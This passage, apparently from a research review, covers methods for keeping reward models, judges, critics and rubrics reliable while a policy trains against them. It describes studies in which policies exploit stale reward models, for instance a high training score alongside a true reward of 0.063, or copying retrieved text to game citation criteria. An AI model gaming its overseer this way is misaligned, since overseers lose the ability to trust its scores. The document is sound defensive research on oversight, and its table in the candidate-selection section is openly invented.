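Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured the effect of an anchor over ten rounds. The task was to find a short program that behaves like a hidden one. Every program combined six simple operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A program's true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The overseer was a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) that predicted this reward from the operations a program contained, without running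 it. In each round, the overseer picked the 32 programs with the highest predicted reward from 512 sampled programs. One version of the overseer stayed frozen, while the other was refitted each round with the true rewards of those 32 programs added to its training data.

Across 60 tasks, the true reward of the frozen overseer's top choice fell from 0.154 to 0.125, while the true reward of the anchored overseer's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306.

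The setting is very artificial. No policy trained on the overseer's scores, so the overseer saw only random programs. Exact labels took almost no effort to get, because a computer can run such programs instantly. Starting weights don't affect the result of a ridge regression, as with linear probes, so the experiment supports using new labels but can't show whether keeping old weights helps.

Reddy and Karmakar also trained a real policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on Python problems for 400 steps of GRPO. The reward model was again a ridge regression, this time on features of the code. In two of the four runs, they refitted it every 25 steps on new labels for a tenth of the policy's recent answers. The table shows averages over the last 25 steps.

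| Source of reward | Score used for training | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model refitted on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results directly | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Recent labels helped a great deal, and accurate ones helped more. The language model's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. These figures come from one seed, and the reward model was deliberately weak.

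Anchors work only where someone can get a trustworthy label, and a few labels may not show how badly the overseer is misjudging the model. Reddy and Karmakar had predicted that the reward model's error on newly labelled answers would track how much it overrated the policy. Over 15 refits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.06. Refitting repaired the reward model, but the measured error was useless for detecting when it overrated the policy.

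### Has the overseer changed, or the policy?

When an assistant's average score falls, either the assistant has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. Because the outputs and their labels never change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge.

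Li tested this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another partway through a stream of 1,200 items. The two versions' average scores differed by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled outputs, one of them re-scored after every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 labelled outputs, one of them re-scored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 4 of 60 on summaries.

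Frequent checking creates a statistical problem, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a new chance to go wrong every time someone runs it. When Li repeated an ordinary significance test after each new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead keeps a running total that works like a gambler's capital. It starts at 1 and grows when the judge's scores move away from the baseline. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the capital $K_t$ has no tendency to grow, which gives

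$$\Pr\big(K_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t\big) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company looks.

A fixed set, like VerifyBench in the Cooper experiment, can't detect staleness, so the company also needs newly labelled outputs from the current policy. If people's standards change, the old human labels become a poor reference, and someone has to relabel the fixed set.

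### Acceptance tests and rollback

Outside labels can also decide whether a new version replaces the old one. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated driving. The policy trained on camera frames from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each of five rounds, it proposed 20 paths for each of 20,000 new frames, a learned critic picked one path per frame, and the policy trained on the picks. The critic predicted a driving score from 0 to 1 that covers collisions, staying on the road and progress.

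Before the first round, the critic's ranking of paths correlated at 0.74 with the true scores on the loop's own frames but only at 0.40 in Boston, a city outside the training data. The critic's picks were slightly better than the policy's own first choices on the loop's frames but worse in Boston.

Huang and colleagues used two methods to refresh the critic every round: refitting it on all the true labels so far, including labels for 2,000 new frames, or training it further to prefer its own picks. Neither method made the critic reliable in Boston. In runs that began from a stronger published policy, its correlation with the true scores there was 0.48 before the first round and between 0.13 and 0.44 after refreshing. Even the true labels came only from the training cities. The methods differ in both their labels and how training continued, so the results don't show whether fresh or warm starts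 work better.

The researchers then added a *sealed judge*, which scored policies on 16,685 Boston frames that the training process could not access. For each recorded drive, they subtracted the old policy's score from the new one's. A betting test like Li's turned these differences into an interval $[L_t, U_t]$ for the average gain after $t$ drives. The test accepted the new policy once $L_t > 0$ and rejected it once $U_t < 0$. If the drives ran out first, the old policy stayed.

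In three runs, the critic trained on its own picks decided which policies to keep. It accepted one new policy in each run, and all three drove worse in Boston than the policies they replaced. The sealed judge accepted none of the 15 candidates in the runs it controlled. Even a perfect critic would not have solved the problem. In the runs from the published policy, a test using exact scores on the loop's own frames would have accepted 8 of 15 candidates, all of which did worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop between the loop's frames and Boston already appeared on unseen drives in the training cities. Resetting the critic's weights could not have fixed this, because the misleading evidence came from the choice of frames.

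A test that rejected everything would also have avoided these losses, so Huang and colleagues checked theirs on 76 pairs of policies whose difference they knew. It accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. In another loop, where the policy imitated expert drivers and did improve, the Boston score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed judge and to 0.649 with the critic. It reached 0.689 with a test that used true scores on the loop's own frames. A strict test can block a series of small improvements. Here, the sealed test was inconclusive on 21 later candidates, which were rolled back although most were slightly better than the policies they would have replaced.

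An acceptance test also can't detect faults missing from its examples. In a separate experiment with a simulated robot arm, the final policies under the sealed judge raised the success rate by an average of 18 percentage points from familiar starting positions and 6 points from new ones.

Updates to the overseer need testing too. In the robot experiment, one refresh used a batch of episodes with no failures. The refreshed classifier then marked all 36 of the next policy's failures as successes, while the original classifier marked none as successes. If an update fails, the company should restore the previous policy, overseer and any score thresholds together, but keep the new labels because they record what went wrong.

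### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

A company can also keep the overseer's weights fixed and update its instructions. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for marking an answer. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. The project involved the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). An answer $y$ receives the score

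$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $J_k(y)$ is the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1.

A language model writes some criteria from search results before training, and these stay in place throughout. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers and writes new criteria, which GPT-4.1-mini applies. Criteria with negative weights penalise tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look more precise. The training code deletes any new criterion that gives every answer the same mark and keeps those whose marks vary most.

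Without the new criteria, average benchmark performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. The benefit is modest compared with the total gain from reinforcement learning, which was almost 12 points. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in agents whose model weights never changed. They improved the agent's *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. After each round, the model wrote criteria based on the agent's failures and used them to grade the agent's attempts without knowing which had succeeded. The ten most informative criteria then guided changes to the harness. A change took effect only if it improved results on separate validation tasks by a set margin.

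| Version (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | Average score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.2 |
| Evolving harness, no rubric | 45.8 |
| Evolving harness, fixed rubric | 44.4 |
| Evolving harness, evolving rubric | 53.7 |

The evolving rubric beat the fixed one in all five kinds of task. The evidence that a stale rubric is worse than none is weaker, because the fixed rubric did worse than no rubric in knowledge work and coding but better in the other three, and the researchers did not repeat these comparisons with other seeds.

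An overseer with fixed weights can't lose plasticity or have its old skills overwritten by new training, but some other kinds of drift can still occur through its instructions. For example, once the policy stops copying text, a criterion against copying gives every answer the same mark, so DR Tulu's training code deletes it. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. Chen and colleagues set unused criteria aside and reactivate them if the failure comes back, but permanently retire those that stay unused for four more rounds. Old criteria take up almost no storage, so a company could keep them all and check each one occasionally.

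New instructions can also change what a score means. In another test, Li kept the judge's weights the same but changed its prompt to instruct it to mark more strictly. Its average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Instructions don't necessarily remove a judge's blind spots. When Reddy and Karmakar showed a language-model judge a record of its past mistakes, its average error in scoring selected programs rose from 0.352 to 0.397. Training a small model to correct the judge's scores instead reduced the error to 0.146. More specific criteria may make the judge's work easier. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the share of criteria that stated a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0% during training, although the paper notes that this describes the form of the criteria, not the quality of the reward.

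*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for exploitation by having a stronger judge from another model family mark the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The comparison would miss any weakness that both judges share. Some methods, such as *EvoRubrics* (2026), train the model that writes the rubrics, so the developer again has to choose that model's starting weights.

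### Warm updates with periodic fresh starts

Under a mixed schedule, the developer would update the existing overseer from day to day to keep up with the policy, and every few rounds would train a new one from scratch on all the stored data as a check. The developer would switch to the new overseer if it did better than the existing one.

This would take much less training than a fresh start every round. In the earlier example of 50 rounds with 4,000 new labels each, retraining on all the labels so far in every round took 5.1 million examples. Retraining only every fifth round takes 1.1 million, and one warm pass over each round's new labels adds 200,000. Replaying old labels during the warm updates would add more.

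No published study seems to have tested this schedule on an overseer for a language model. The closest precedent is the resets that Nikishin and colleagues used in game-playing and robot agents. The networks recovered quickly after each reset, but the researchers always switched to the reset network without first checking whether it was better.

*When to Retrain* (2026) studies classifiers on streams of changing data. Between full retrainings, the classifiers are either updated on every new example or left frozen. The changes in the data are simulated and don't depend on the classifier, whereas an overseer affects the answers it will later judge. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025) compares small updates with a full refresh for models that must keep up with changing software. A model with a newer base did best on new code, though small updates narrowed the gap. The newer base had been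 trained on more recent code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting weights.

Checking an updated overseer against one retrained from scratch has two weaknesses. Both overseers learn from the same labels, so they may make the same mistakes. The policy may also have trained against the updated overseer for several rounds before the fresh one reveals a problem, and new labels alone won't undo what the policy learned.

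### Choosing between two candidates

Suppose the company has collected 4,000 new comparisons from its current assistant, labelled by people. It could run one round as follows:

1. **Divide the labels.** Add 2,500 comparisons to the cumulative training data. Keep 500 for deciding when to stop training and setting the score scale, and 1,000 for the final test.
2. **Train the candidates.** Start one from the previous overseer's weights and one from the base model. Give both the same data in the same order, and stop each when its loss on the 500 comparisons stops falling. Train another fresh candidate with a different random seed to see how much results vary by chance.
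3. **Test old failures.** Keep about 200 comparisons for each known fault out of training permanently. Compare each candidate with the best score any past overseer achieved on that fault, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed.
4. **Test new outputs.** Measure accuracy on the 1,000 new comparisons. Also let each candidate choose the best of 16 answers to some new prompts, and ask people to compare the choices where the candidates disagree. This looks for errors among the highest-scoring answers.
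5. **Test calibration.** Set each candidate's scale on the 500 comparisons, then measure its Brier score on the 1,000. Realign the zero point before using any old thresholds.
6. **Choose by a rule written in advance.** Reject any candidate that falls more than 5 points below the best past score on an old fault. Among the rest, choose the one that does better on new outputs, provided the difference is larger than chance would explain and its calibration is no worse.

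The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test | Previous overseer | Warm candidate | Fresh candidate | Fresh, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on old invented references (%) | 94.0 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 92.5 |
| Accuracy on new outputs (%) | 66.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Brier score on new outputs | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.194 |

The warm candidate scores highest on new outputs, but its lead is tiny. Suppose it and the first fresh candidate disagree on 150 of the 1,000 comparisons, with the warm one right on 80 and the fresh one right on 70. Two equally good overseers would split at least that unevenly nearly half the time. The warm candidate's 10-point loss on invented references is much harder to dismiss as chance, and it breaks the rule, so the company should choose the fresh candidate.

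If both candidates passed and performed equally well, the fresh one would be a sensible choice, because the company could rebuild it from the base model and the stored data. If the warm one performed clearly better on new outputs, that would justify keeping it. If neither beat the previous overseer, the company should keep using the previous one and investigate the new labels.

The company should then train the policy briefly against the chosen overseer and have people compare the updated policy's answers to hidden prompts with the old policy's. Every few rounds, it could also train a new policy against the frozen overseer, as McKinney and colleagues did. These tests will miss any fault that is absent from the old failures and that the labellers also overlook.

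### Isolating the effect of starting weights

One round can show which candidate is better now, but the effects of old weights may take many rounds to appear. Researchers could run Wolf and colleagues' simulated setup for ten or more rounds with three kinds of reward model:

- **Warm:** continues from its previous weights and makes one pass over the cumulative data each round.
- **Fresh:** returns to the base model each round and makes one pass over the same data.
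- **Matched fresh:** returns to the base model each round and trains on every example the warm model has processed so far, with the same repeats but in shuffled order.

The third version, matched fresh, is needed because by round ten a warm model has had far more training than a fresh one. Comparing warm with fresh shows the total effect of keeping the weights. The matched fresh model gets the same examples and number of updates as the warm one, so comparing those two shows the effect of training order.

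The experiment needs two stages. The first measures the direct effect of starting weights by giving all three reward models identical data from one shared policy. That policy should train against the warm model in half the runs and the fresh model in the other half, since a policy learns to exploit whichever model trains it. The second stage adds the effect of each reward model on its own future data. In this stage, each reward model trains its own policy, which restarts from the same original weights every round.

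The researchers should mainly measure the policy's true score at several fixed KL divergences after round ten. After every round, they should also track the overseer's performance on old failures, its calibration and its ability to learn new comparisons. They could add runs that introduce wrong labels in round three and delete them after round five, because retraining from scratch should have its clearest advantage in those runs.

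At the rate of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the second stage would take about 3,200 GPU hours for ten rounds with three reward models and eight seeds, compared with 27,000 for DR Tulu's final training run. The researchers should also train pairs of fresh models that differ only in their random seed. If warm and fresh models differ no more than the two models in each pair do, a company working under similar conditions could choose between them on cost.
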